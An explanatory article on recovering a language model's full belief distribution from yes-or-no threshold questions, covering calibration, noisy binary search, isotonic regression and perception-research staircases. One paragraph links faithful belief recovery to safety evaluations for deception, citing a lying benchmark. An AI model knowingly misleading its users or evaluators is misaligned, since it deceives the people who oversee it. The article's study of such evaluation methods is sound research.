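# Recovering a language model's full belief distribution from yes-or-no threshold questions

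## What would it mean to recover a belief distribution from yes-or-no answers?

A belief distribution is the full set of probabilities that a respondent assigns to the possible values of an unknown quantity, such as next year's wheat harvest. A threshold question asks whether that quantity is above a given number. Researchers have asked people such questions for decades in perception studies, interviews with experts and surveys of what people would pay. The same questions can be put to a language model, and enough answers might reveal its whole distribution. But the answers might not fit any single distribution, or they might fit one that doesn't match the world. Most of the direct evidence on models concerns the probability of a single yes-or-no event, which is much less information than a distribution.

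### What a model's answer is

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. It first produces a raw score for each token, the logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If only "Yes" and "No" are possible, just the gap between their two logits matters. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, write the token probability of the positive answer as

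S = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₊ − z₋))

where z₊ and z₋ are the logits of the two answers. A gap of 0.4 in favour of "Yes" gives S ≈ 0.60. In practice the same answer can come as more than one token, so *RBCorr* (2026), a method for correcting a model's preference for particular answers, adds up the probabilities of "Yes" with and without a space in front.

Software then has to pick a token. Greedy decoding takes the one with the highest score, so a model with S = 0.60 answers "Yes" every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, after dividing the logits by a setting called temperature. *Create chat completion*, a reference page for one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, gives a temperature range of 0 to 2, with higher values making the output more random. At temperature 1, the model with S = 0.60 answers "Yes" 60% of the time; at 0.5 it does so 69% of the time, and at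 2 only 55%. The response frequency, meaning the share of yes answers when the same question is asked many times, therefore depends partly on a setting unrelated to the question about bicycles. Repeated answers can also differ for technical reasons, and OpenAI does not guarantee identical output even when the user fixes the random seed.

Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer. The token probability of "Yes" then depends on that reasoning, which may differ from run to run. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured this effect for single events. Using Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, they sampled five separate passages of reasoning about each case, then asked repeatedly for a numerical probability after each passage. About half the variation in the numbers for a given case came from which passage the model was continuing. A single yes-or-no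 answer therefore reflects one line of reasoning, and it takes many runs to average over the lines the model might have taken.

A model's answer to one threshold question can affect its answer to the next. If it has just answered "Is it above 35?", that question and its answer are part of the input when it answers "Is it above 50?". Asking each question in a new conversation removes this problem. An interviewer can't do the same with a human expert, who has already heard the earlier questions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that asking people for their beliefs can contaminate what they do next, and avoids this with models by eliciting beliefs and choices in separate contexts.

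### Why settle for yes or no?

There are two more direct routes: read the token probabilities, or ask the model for a number.

The first route is unavailable for some leading models. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells developers to remove requests for token log-probabilities, and any temperature setting, whenever reasoning is on. Two of the models it covers, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, cannot run with reasoning off. Anthropic has also restricted settings. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 can reject a request that sets the temperature, and users cannot disable thinking on Claude Opus 5.5. All of these interfaces still return a plain yes or no, and some have a setting that favours chosen tokens, which can be used to recover the hidden probabilities indirectly.

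Even with full access, a token probability may not be the probability one wants. Chen and Li (2026) observe in *Probability Contracts* that next-token probabilities, the likelihoods of exact strings, and percentages written out as text are all called "probability", and that each needs an explicit mapping to the event in question. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a token probability of 0.98 when asked whether more than 35% of households own a bicycle. The model may be 98% sure, or it may be only 75% sure but almost always answer "Yes" at that level of confidence.

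Small models often give poor probabilities when asked for a number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, asked for their confidence as a percentage, give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. The wording of the request also affects the answer. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) set 0.60 as the minimum correlation between differently worded requests if the answers reflect a stable inner quantity, and found a correlation of 0.126 between two of them.

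Stronger models do better, which weakens this argument for threshold questions. Smolin and Wilder predicted a model's decisions and other judgements about an event, first from all its remaining answers and then from one stated probability alone. For the best models, the stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of remaining answers. If a frontier model can already state a decent probability for one event, threshold questions are worth the extra queries only if they are more faithful or recover parts of a distribution that the model states badly.

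### The curve and the plane

In the bicycle example, someone wants to know what percentage of a country's households own a bicycle, and a model holds the following beliefs (the numbers are invented).

| x, percentage of households | F(x), probability that the true figure is at or below x |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 |
| 35 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.50 |
| 65 | 0.75 |
| 80 | 0.90 |

F is the cumulative distribution. The table lists quantiles when read from right to left. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. The 10% quantile is 20, and the 50% quantile, or median, is 50. Subtracting two values of F gives the probability of the range between them. For example, F(65) − F(35) = 0.50, so the model assigns a 50% probability to the figure lying between 35 and 65. It assigns 80% to the range from 20 to 80.

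F can be plotted as a curve, with values x on the horizontal axis and probabilities p on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the bottom left, never falls, and reaches 1 by the time x gets to 100. Recovering the belief distribution means determining this curve. Five points do not fully determine it, because the last 10% of the probability could sit just above 80 or close to 100, and the curve could climb evenly or jump between 35 and 50.

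A *value question* is a threshold question about the quantity itself, such as "Is it above 35?". It specifies a value x and leaves F(x) unknown. The model has to reduce a 75% belief to one word, and if it always picks the more likely side, it will answer yes at every threshold below 50 and no at every threshold above. The point where the answers change gives only the median. A far more confident model with F(48) = 0.10, F(50) = 0.50 and F(52) = 0.90 would give the same answers to every such question. Recovering the width of the distribution from value questions means relying on response frequencies and assuming that a 75% belief produces 75% yes answers, which the temperature arithmetic already gives reason to doubt.

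A *chance question* asks about a probability and specifies both coordinates of a point. For example, "Is the chance that the figure is at or below 35 greater than 40%?" specifies the point (35, 0.40). The curve's height at x = 35 is only 0.25, so this point lies above the curve and the answer is no. The point (35, 0.20) lies below the curve, so the answer there is yes. Varying p with x fixed at 35 locates the height of the curve, F(35), where the answer switches, while varying x with p fixed at 0.25 locates the 25% quantile. Because the curve never falls, each answer also determines the answers at other points. If (35, 0.40) is above the curve, so is every point up and to the left of it.

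Reversing the wording of the question reverses the answer, but the question still tests whether F(35) is below 0.40. The answer to "Is the chance that the figure exceeds 35 above 60%?" is yes, because 1 − F(35) is 0.75. That chance is above 60% exactly when F(35) is below 0.40.

The phrase "above or below p" is therefore ambiguous, because p could be a value on the horizontal axis or a probability on the vertical axis. The two are easy to confuse for bicycle ownership, since both are percentages. If asked whether ownership is above or below 60%, the model should answer "below", because more than half of its probability lies under 60%. But it should answer "above" if asked whether the probability that ownership exceeds 35% is above or below 60%.

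A *decision question* tests whether the model's probability for an event is above a threshold by asking it to make a choice, without mentioning probability. For example, the model could be offered a bet that gains r points if the event happens and loses one point if it does not. If the event has probability p, the expected gain is pr − (1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than 1/(r + 1). Suppose the event is that bicycle ownership is at or below 35%. The model should refuse the bet at r = 2, where the threshold is 33.3%, and accept it at r = 4, where the threshold is 20%. Those two choices put F(35) between 0.20 and 0.333.

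Smolin and Wilder used this arithmetic, for single events, to write sets of prompts that should be interchangeable. One version told the model to act above a stated probability, another offered the equivalent bet, and a third said how many times worse a missed case would be than a false alarm. Weaker models treated the versions differently, often acting only at a higher probability when the action was a bet. These differences were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they plotted. A reluctance to bet could reflect a preference for caution rather than an error. This ambiguity is a persistent problem with decision questions, because the answers depend on the respondent's values as well as its beliefs. Yamin and colleagues think it is hard to justify assuming that a language model has particular preferences, and they design their tests to work without that assumption.

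In a case from Chen and Li, a threshold turned a moderate difference in reported probabilities into opposite decisions. They gave Jev, a hosted decision service, a small artificial world in which the probability of an event was exactly 220/317, or about 0.694. Jev reported 0.84 through one interface and 0.97 through another. A wrong answer carried a loss of 1 and declining to answer a loss of 0.10, so answering made sense only at a probability of 0.90 or more. The report of 0.84 therefore led to declining, while the report of 0.97 led to answering, with an expected loss of about 0.306, about three times the loss from declining.

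### Calibrated, and possibly useless

Under Plaud and colleagues' definition for single events, a forecaster is calibrated if, among all the cases where it assigns probability s, the event occurs in a share s of them. Checking this takes many questions, because a calibrated forecaster will sometimes give a low probability to what turns out to be true. If the true bicycle figure is 18%, for example, the model gave only a 10% probability to the range containing it (20% or less), but outcomes with that probability should sometimes happen.

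The requirement is stricter for whole distributions. Over many quantities, the true value should fall at or below the 10% quantile a tenth of the time, at or below the median half of the time, and likewise for every other quantile. A common partial check is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside intervals meant to contain them with a given probability. The bicycle model's range from 20 to 80 is an 80% interval. If the model produces 80% intervals for a thousand quantities, about eight hundred should contain the true value.

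None of this makes a distribution informative. Suppose that bicycle ownership varies across a thousand towns exactly as in the table, with a tenth of the towns at or below 20%, a quarter at or below 35%, and so on. A respondent that knows nothing about any particular town can give the table as its answer for every town. It will be perfectly calibrated, and its 80% intervals will cover 80% of the towns, but its answers will not distinguish towns with high ownership from towns with low ownership. Its distributions lack sharpness, which is concentration on a narrow range of values. A well-informed respondent might give 80% intervals only ten percentage points wide and still cover 80% of the towns. Sharpness is of little use without calibration, because anyone can write down a narrow interval.

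Under a strictly proper scoring rule, only reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. Plaud and colleagues set out the standard split of this expected score into one part for calibration error and another for how well the forecasts separate the cases, so such a rule rewards both qualities. One example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), where lower is better. Suppose the event "more than 35% of households in this town own a bicycle" is true of 75% of towns. A respondent that says 0.75 for every town is calibrated and scores 0.1875 on average. Another respondent says 0.95 for three quarters of the towns and 0.15 for the rest, and the event is true of 95% of the first group and 15% of the second. This respondent is equally calibrated but scores 0.0675 because its forecasts separate the towns.

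### Faithful recovery and calibrated recovery

Recovering a model's belief distribution can mean finding the distribution the model actually holds, errors included (faithful recovery), or finding one that matches the world (calibrated recovery). Yamin and colleagues make this distinction for single events, where a decision maker can sincerely hold miscalibrated beliefs and a model can state probabilities that don't reflect what governs its decisions.

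The aims conflict whenever the model is overconfident. Suppose its 80% intervals contain the truth only half the time. A faithful method should return those narrow intervals, while a calibrated method would widen them, perhaps a great deal, based on past misses. The widened curve would then be a worse guide to which bets the model accepts.

Faithful recovery also requires an account of what it means for a model to hold a belief, and researchers mostly define this by behaviour. Smolin and Wilder treat a belief as a hidden number between 0 and 1 that underlies many answers. For each of 500 cases in three settings (screening for kidney disease, the bluffing game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments), they collected 16 responses from a model, some of them probability judgements and others decisions. They then inferred the hidden number from some of the responses and used it to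 predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the outcomes correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models scored much lower. The paper grants that a sceptic can accept these results and still deny that the model believes anything. Recovery needs only the predictive sense of belief, but recovering a full distribution would mean inferring a hidden curve instead of a single number, which is much more to infer.

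Yamin and colleagues test whether a stated probability captures everything a model knows about an event. If it does, then once we have that probability, the model's choice should not further help predict whether the event happens. For example, a model might give two groups of patients the same 30% chance of a disease but recommend treatment for only one. If that group turns out to have the disease more often, the model was using information that its stated 30% left out. They found such omissions across four medical settings, though they were small in the strongest models. The same test could be applied to a belief distribution recovered from threshold questions, by checking whether the model's decisions help predict the truth once the distribution is known. If the distribution is complete, they should not.

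Safety evaluators have a use for both kinds of recovery. Deception means knowingly misleading someone, so a test for it needs to establish what the model believed, and a calibrated but unfaithful curve would not help with that. Smolin and Wilder note that MASK, an evaluation of lying, explicitly presumes that models have beliefs one can elicit. Calibration matters when somebody acts on the model's numbers, and sometimes an evaluator needs to know about both faithfulness and calibration. Yamin and colleagues give the example of a medical agent that fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may be strongly averse to bothering the patient. The transcript looks the same in either case, so a developer who cannot recover the agent's beliefs cannot tell which problem to fix.

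## How many questions does it take?

If a model's answers always agree with its belief distribution, a few questions are enough to recover it. In the bicycle example, the model's F(20), the chance it assigns to ownership being at or below 20%, is 0.10. A questioner can find this value by bisection, asking each time whether the chance is above or below some p and halving the remaining range with each answer.

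| Threshold p | Answer | F(20) lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | below | 0 and 0.25 |
| 0.125 | below | 0 and 0.125 |
| 0.0625 | above | 0.0625 and 0.125 |
| 0.09375 | above | 0.09375 and 0.125 |

Five answers leave a range 1/32 wide, from about 0.094 to 0.125. Seven would leave one less than 0.01 wide. Getting five answers at each of 35, 50, 65 and 80 as well brings the total to 25 and gives five points on the curve, each to within about three percentage points.

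No method can do much better than this. A series of k yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2^k possibilities, so picking one range out of 32 takes five answers. Finding five values together may take slightly fewer answers than finding them separately, because the curve never falls. For example, F(35) cannot be in a lower range than F(20). That leaves 376,992 ways to place the five values. Since 2^18 is 262,144, any method needs at least 19 answers to guarantee the result.

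Bisection on x is just as quick. With p fixed at 0.25, seven chance questions locate the 25% quantile to within one percentage point of ownership.

### What five points leave open

Even if the questioner knew the five values exactly, F(42) could be anything from 0.25 to 0.50. The mean of the distribution could be anything from 42 to 58, depending on whether the probability in each gap is at the left or right end.

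Joining the points with straight lines gives F(42) ≈ 0.37, assuming the probability is spread evenly across each gap. The other common approach is to fit a curve from a chosen family to the points. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) describes both for forecasting systems that output only a few quantiles, along with a hybrid that interpolates in the middle and attaches a fitted tail at each end. It warns that fitted tails come from the assumed family rather than the forecast. If a system learned only the quantiles from 10% to 90%, retraining it is more reliable than extrapolating below 1% or above 99%. A questioner can instead ask more questions about the tails, which is easier than retraining.

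A perfect fit at the known points is no protection. One flexible family is the metalog, which *Quantile Forecast Matching* gives as a formula for the quantile at probability p:

Q(p) = a₁ + a₂ ln(p/(1 − p)) + a₃(p − 0.5)

*Quantile Forecast Matching with a Bayesian Quantile Gaussian Process Model* (2025) uses the formula as a test case. With a₁ = 50, a₂ ≈ 13.65 and a₃ = 0, it passes through all five bicycle points. It also assigns a 2.5% probability to ownership below 0% and another 2.5% to ownership above 100%.

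*On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (Gosling, 2008) works through a similar case for human experts. An expert states a median and two quartiles that match a normal distribution, but a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, fits them equally well. Gosling then added the 10% and 90% quantiles, but allowed each stated percentile to be off by 2.5 percentage points either way and each value to be slightly imprecise. Practically any symmetric, single-peaked distribution still fitted. Five rounds of bisection leave a range about three percentage points wide, compared with Gosling's five, so the questioner in the bicycle example is only a little better off.

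Oakley and O'Hagan object that fitting a standard family forces the expert's beliefs into that family and ignores all the other distributions that would have fitted equally well. They propose a nonparametric method that addresses both faults. In practice, people often have to fit a distribution anyway. For example, a large survey of AI researchers collected three pairs of year and probability from each respondent for various milestones. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that turning each set of three pairs into a continuous distribution takes judgement calls.

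### When some answers are wrong

Ordinary bisection cannot recover from a mistake. If the model wrongly answers "above" at 0.5, every later question tests a value above 0.5, and the search never reaches the correct value of 0.10.

Probabilistic bisection avoids this by never ruling anything out. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, describe the basic version, in which every answer is correct with the same known probability c, greater than one half. The questioner keeps a probability density over where F(20) might be. (This density describes the questioner's uncertainty about one number, and is not the model's belief distribution.) The procedure repeats three steps:

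1. Ask at the median of the current density.
2. Multiply the density by 2c on the side that the answer points to, and by 2(1 − c) on the other side.
3. Find the new median.

With c = 0.8 and a flat starting density, the answer "below" at 0.5 raises the density under 0.5 to 1.6 and lowers the rest to 0.4. This puts 80% of the probability below 0.5 and moves the median to 0.3125. Another "below" moves it to about 0.195. If the model then mistakenly answers "above", the next question is at about 0.269, but 20% of the probability is still below 0.195, and later correct answers can increase it again. Adaptive tests in perception research, such as QUEST, use similar updating.

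The number of questions needed rises steeply as wrong answers become more common. *Noisy searching* (Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański, 2021) proves that finding one position among n takes about log₂(n)/(1 − H) questions, where c is the probability that an answer is wrong and H = −c log₂ c − (1 − c) log₂(1 − c). The quantity 1 − H is the information in one answer, in bits. For the 32 ranges of the bicycle example, the formula gives the following numbers of questions.

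| Share of answers that are correct | Bits per answer | Answers to find one range in 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 9 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 18 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 172 |

The real numbers would be higher, because the formula leaves out smaller terms that matter when n is only 32.

A constant error rate is also unrealistic. A model that puts F(20) at 0.10 should reliably reject 0.5, but it might answer almost at random when the threshold is 0.11. Each answer therefore becomes less informative as the search approaches the target. Frazier and colleagues handle this by repeating each question until one answer has a large enough lead. After m repeats, the lead must reach √(2m(ln(m + 1) − ln γ)), where γ is a number the questioner chooses. With γ = 0.1, the leading answer is wrong at most 5% of the time. Ten unanimous answers are then enough, but if only 60% of the answers are correct,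 it takes roughly 400. Counting every repeat, the error in the estimate shrinks slightly more slowly than one over the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes slightly more than four times as many questions.

Another option is to accept an approximate answer. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, treat the thresholds as a row of n coins, each at least as likely to land heads as the one before. Their method finds where the chance of heads crosses a target τ, to within a tolerance ε, in about 2τ(1 − τ)/ε² × ln n flips. For 100 thresholds spaced 0.01 apart, a target of 50% and a tolerance of ten percentage points, this comes to about 230 answers. The tolerance applies to the response frequency, so the precision of the estimate of F(20) depends on how sharply the model switches from one answer to the other.

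The same paper shows that an algorithm with a better theoretical guarantee can need more samples in practice. For two well-known algorithms by Karp and Kleinberg, the number of samples grows more slowly with n than it does for bisection with repeated questions. But their constant factors are so large that Gretta and Price estimate the better one would need fewer samples than repetition only when n exceeds 10 to the power of 10^11. In the experiments, with a tolerance of 0.1 and at least a thousand coins, repetition used fewer samples than both. The new method used fewer still, by a factor of 2.3 at a billion coins.

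A more specific account of the noise can help. Perhaps the model uses a slightly different figure for F(20) on each run, say 0.10 plus normally distributed noise, and compares that figure with the threshold correctly. *Near-Optimal Target Learning With Stochastic Binary Signals* (Chakraborty, Das and Magdon-Ismail, 2012) studies this kind of noise. Its update multiplies the density at each candidate value v by the probability of the observed answer if v were the true value. For a threshold θ and noise with standard deviation σ, the probability of "above" is Φ((v − θ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Under its formulas for a normal density, a yes-or-no answer at the current mean reduces the variance by 2/π, or about 64%, of the amount that seeing the noisy figure itself would. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, about 40 answers at well-chosen thresholds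 would estimate F(20) with a standard error of 0.01.

### When each answer is a fresh draw

Value questions can reveal more than the median if, each time it is asked one, the model draws a value at random from its belief distribution and compares it with the threshold. Such a model answers no to "Is it above 35?" with probability F(35), so the share of no answers estimates F(35). Whether models answer this way is an empirical question.

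The standard error of the share over m repeats is √(F(1 − F)/m). With a hundred repeats, it is 0.05 at the median and 0.03 where F = 0.10. Testing five values a hundred times each takes 500 answers, twenty times as many as error-free bisection, and the result is less precise at the median than five rounds of bisection.

The obvious way to recover F at all n possible values is to pick a threshold at random for each question and average the answers at each value. Meister and Nietert show in *Learning with Comparison Feedback* that this takes on the order of n log(n)/ε² questions to get every estimate within ε of the truth with probability at least 3/4. The method ignores the fact that F never falls, but when ε is about 1/n or smaller, no method can do fundamentally better. Each value of F can then move up or down by ε without breaking the order, so the values are like n separate coins, and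 flipping one reveals nothing about the others.

With a coarser error target, neighbouring values do constrain each other. About 1/ε quantiles describe the whole curve to within ε, and a noisy binary search can find each one in about log(n)/ε² queries, for a total of about log(n)/ε³. In *Non-Stochastic CDF Estimation Using Threshold Queries*, Okoroafor, Gupta and colleagues (2023) reach the same total with a different algorithm that works even when the draws follow no fixed distribution. They also prove that, up to a constant factor, every method with one query per draw needs at least min(n, 1/ε) × log(n)/ε² queries.

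This is mostly discouraging for the bicycle questioner. With ε = 0.05, 1/ε is 20, so with only five thresholds the lower bound already matches the simple method. The simple method, which uses random thresholds, has the better proven guarantee up to around 300 values. For 100 values, the guarantees are about 800,000 queries for random thresholds and 2.4 million for Okoroafor and colleagues' algorithm. For 10,000 values, they are 135 million and 4.7 million. All of these guarantees are very cautious. By the usual normal approximation, about 900 repeats at each of 100 values, or 90,000 answers in total, would achieve the same accuracy.

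A continuous quantity has infinitely many possible thresholds. Okoroafor and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can cover them all without further assumptions. The questioner has to choose a resolution, such as whole percentages, and lose any finer detail.

Estimating only the mean can take far fewer questions. Lau and Scarlett (2026), in *Order-Optimal Sequential 1-Bit Mean Estimation in General Tail Regimes*, also allow one query per draw. The width of the search range adds only a logarithmic term to the number of queries if the questioner chooses thresholds based on earlier answers, but if the questioner fixes all thresholds in advance, the number grows in proportion to the ratio of the search range to the spread of the distribution. Suppose the question is the size of a harvest, and the search range is a thousand times wider than the model's uncertainty. Nearly all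 thresholds fixed in advance would fall where the answer is almost certain. About ten adaptive questions would find the right region, and the remaining questions could use thresholds within it.

### Fitting a curve that never falls

Random variation can make the estimated curve fall, which a cumulative distribution cannot do. Suppose a questioner asks 100 questions at each of the thresholds 45, 50 and 55, and the estimated shares of draws at or below them are 0.44, 0.55 and 0.51. Isotonic regression finds the never-falling curve with the smallest total squared distance from the data. The usual algorithm, pool-adjacent-violators, replaces neighbouring values that are out of order with their average. Here it returns 0.44, 0.53 and 0.53. If that average had been below 0.44, the algorithm would have averaged all three values. When the thresholds have different numbers of answers, it weights each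 share by its number of answers.

The method works even if the questioner uses each threshold only once. Suppose 1 means the draw is at or below the threshold, 0 means it is above, and single questions at 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 give 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The 1 at 30 is out of order with the zeros at 40 and 50, so the fit averages these three answers and the curve becomes 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1. Six thresholds give a crude estimate, but hundreds would give a usable one.

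Statisticians call this current status data. Tang, Banerjee and Kosorok (2012), in *Likelihood based inference for current status data on a grid*, give the example of mice exposed to a carcinogen. Researchers can dissect each mouse only once, which shows whether it has developed a tumour by that day but not when the tumour appeared. The likelihood of a candidate curve F is the product of F(t) for every mouse with a tumour at its dissection time t and 1 − F(t) for every mouse without one. Groeneboom (2025), in *Nonparametric Least Squares Estimators for Interval Censoring*, restates the standard result that the curve with the highest likelihood is the isotonic regression of the zeros and ones. The questioner therefore doesn't have to choose a family of distributions or a degree of smoothing.

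This freedom reduces precision. When every threshold is different, the error at a given point shrinks with the cube root of the number of answers, so halving it takes eight times as many answers. With a few thresholds and many repeats, the error at each threshold shrinks with the square root, so halving it takes only four times as many. Tang and colleagues show that the switch between these rates happens when the number of distinct thresholds grows in proportion to the cube root of the number of answers. For a thousand answers the cube root is ten, but the exact dividing line also depends on a scaling constant. With far fewer thresholds, the shares are almost always in the right order already, and isotonic regression leaves them unchanged.

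*Maximum smoothed likelihood estimation and smoothed maximum likelihood estimation* (2010) shows that if the true curve is smooth enough to have two derivatives, halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many answers instead of eight times as many. Smoothness may be a poor assumption for a model's beliefs, because a model might put a lump of probability on a round number or on a figure it has partly memorized.

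### When the same error comes back

Nearly all of these numbers assume independent errors, meaning that a mistake on one question does not make a mistake on the next more likely. Probabilistic bisection is especially vulnerable when this assumption fails. With c = 0.8, each answer multiplies the odds in favour of one side by four. If a model under greedy decoding gives the same wrong answer to the same question three times, the questioner will treat this as odds of 64 to 1 for the wrong side, even though the two repeats added no information.

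Partial dependence between answers also reduces the information they provide. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, the preceding passage of reasoning accounted for half the variation in the stated probabilities of single events. If the same is true of yes-or-no answers, a hundred answers collected as twenty after each of five passages provide only as much information as about 9.5 independent ones. Generating new reasoning for every answer would avoid this loss.

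Even when errors are independent, choosing thresholds adaptively can lead to mistakes in the analysis. Dereniowski and colleagues found such a mistake in an influential earlier proof about noisy binary search. The proof treated the answers to queries in a certain region as independent coin flips, even though earlier answers had determined which queries fell there. The same mistake is easy to make with a model, for example by running a bisection and reporting the share of yes answers near the end as an estimate of F. Current status methods avoid the problem by requiring thresholds that don't depend on the draws.

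Okoroafor and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need independent draws. It recovers the distribution of whatever draws occurred, even if an adversary chose them. This protects against drift but not against bias in the answers. Suppose the model answers yes regardless of the question in 10% of runs, and otherwise answers from a fresh draw. If F(20) is 0.10, it will answer yes to "Is it at or below 20%?" 19% of the time. Ten thousand repeats give an estimate of 0.19 with a standard error of 0.004. A million repeats would cut the standard error to 0.0004 but leave the estimate at 0.19.

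## What do staircase methods from perception research offer?

Perception researchers have long dealt with respondents who sometimes answer yes whatever the question. In a typical hearing experiment, a listener sits through many trials with faint tones of different strengths and says each time whether there was a tone. The psychometric function is the curve that gives the chance of a yes at each strength. Wichmann and Hill (2001) use the general form

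ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) G(x; α, β)

where x is the strength and G is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The parameter α sets where the curve rises, and β sets how steeply. The guess rate γ is the chance of a yes when there is no tone at all, and the lapse rate λ is the chance of a no however strong the tone is. Perception researchers call the location of the rise the threshold. It is a property of the listener, unlike the threshold in a threshold question, which the questioner chooses.

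In the question "Is the figure at or below x?", the number x replaces the tone's strength. The earlier model that said yes in 10% of runs whatever x was has γ = 0.10 and λ = 0. If a model answers every question from a fresh draw, without guesses or lapses, its response curve is its belief curve F. A method that finds the tone strength at which a listener says yes 75% of the time will then find the model's 75% quantile.

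### Fixed levels and simple staircases

In the method of constant stimuli, the experimenter picks several stimulus strengths in advance, presents each one many times in random order, and fits a curve to the shares of yes answers. *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (Levitt, 1971) gives the rule of thumb that the strengths should run from about the 10% point to the 90% point, which often takes a preliminary experiment to find. The wide range lets the experimenter check the curve's shape, but most of the answers are wasted if only one point is needed. Slopes estimated from small samples also vary a lot and can be badly biased. With a language model, this method can run all the questions at once in fresh contexts, while an adaptive method has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question.

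A simple staircase lowers x by a fixed step after every yes and raises it by the same step after every no. Here is an invented run on the bicycle example, starting at 70 with a step of 10.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or below | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Answer | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

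The staircase changes direction at 50, 60, 40, 60, 40 and 60. These six reversals average 51.7, close to the model's median of 50. Levitt recommends continuing for at least six or eight reversals and averaging an even number of them to reduce bias. In experiments with fewer than 30 trials, this average was more efficient than a maximum-likelihood fit.

The staircase needs only one assumption, that the chance of a yes rises with x. It can also follow a listener whose threshold drifts during the test. For staircases with shrinking steps, Levitt puts the loss of efficiency at 25% if the first step is twice the best size, and at close to 100% if it is half the best size. A questioner who doesn't know how wide the model's belief distribution is should therefore start with large steps.

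### Aiming at other quantiles

A simple staircase finds only the 50% point. That point is useless in a common experiment where the listener says which of two intervals contained a tone, because guessing alone gives 50% correct answers. Levitt's transformed rules find other points by requiring several positive answers in a row before lowering x.

Take the rule "two down, one up", which lowers x after two consecutive yeses and raises it after any no. If the chance of a yes at the current level is p, two consecutive yeses have probability p². Otherwise the staircase goes up, with probability 1 − p². It has no tendency to move either way when these are equal:

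p² = 1 − p², so p² = 0.5 and p = √0.5 ≈ 0.707

With "three down, one up", the condition is p³ = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.794. If the rule instead requires several nos in a row to go up and only one yes to go down, the targets are these values subtracted from 1. For two nos, (1 − p)² = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.293.

No rule of this kind hits exactly 75%. Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, reacts to every answer instead, but makes the steps unequal. On average, the staircase stands still when

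p × (step down) = (1 − p) × (step up)

For p = 0.75, the step up has to be three times the step down. (The paper's printed equation swaps the two steps, but the rule that follows it is correct.) In Kaernbach's simulations, the weighted method needed about 10% fewer trials than the two-down, one-up method to reach the same precision.

A rule's target is easy to get wrong. Kaernbach describes an earlier method in which every error raised the level and each correct answer had a one-in-three chance of lowering it. This method settles where p/3 = 1 − p, with p the probability of a correct answer, which gives 75%. Its inventors thought it was comparable to three down, one up and would settle at 79%.

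If the bicycle model's response curve equals its belief curve, each rule converges to a different quantile. The x values in this table come from linear interpolation between the five known points.

| Lower x after | Raise x after | Share of yes at target | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes | 4 nos in a row | 15.9% | 25.9 |
| 1 yes | 2 nos in a row | 29.3% | 37.6 |
| 1 yes | 1 no | 50% | 50 |
| 2 yeses in a row | 1 no | 70.7% | 62.4 |
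| 3 yeses in a row | 1 no | 79.4% | 69.4 |
| 4 yeses in a row | 1 no | 84.1% | 74.1 |
| 1 yes (by 1 unit) | 1 no (by 3 units) | 75% | 65 |
| 1 yes (by 9 units) | 1 no (by 1 unit) | 10% | 20 |

Under a two-down, one-up rule, the questioner in the invented run above would have stayed at 70 after the first yes and asked again. Five weighted staircases, with up-to-down step ratios of 1:9, 1:3, 1:1, 3:1 and 9:1, could recover all five points of the bicycle curve.

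### QUEST and psi

Staircases use only the last few answers to choose the next level. QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, uses every answer so far. It starts with a probability distribution over the listener's threshold, updates it after each answer, and presents the next tone at the most probable value. According to the documentation of Psychtoolbox, a software package for such experiments, later recommendations were to use the mean or a quantile of the distribution instead. The updating resembles probabilistic bisection, except that the weight of an answer depends on how far the tone is from each candidate threshold.

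Placing tones near the estimated threshold makes sense because answers there are the most informative. King-Smith (1994) explains that a tone detected 100% of the time must be well above the threshold but could be one log unit above it or two, while a tone detected 50% of the time must be close to the threshold.

QUEST updates its distribution using the chance of each answer, which it calculates from an assumed psychometric function. Watson and Fitzhugh compared such methods with the method of constant stimuli on a simulated observer that had a slope parameter of 3.5, a guess rate of 0.5 and a 1% rate of finger errors. The assumed slope is a serious drawback for recovering a belief distribution. If response shares do reflect beliefs, the slope shows how wide the distribution is, so QUEST would be assuming the width we want to estimate. The slope matters in perception research too, because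 two experimental conditions may give equal thresholds but different slopes (Kuss, 2005).

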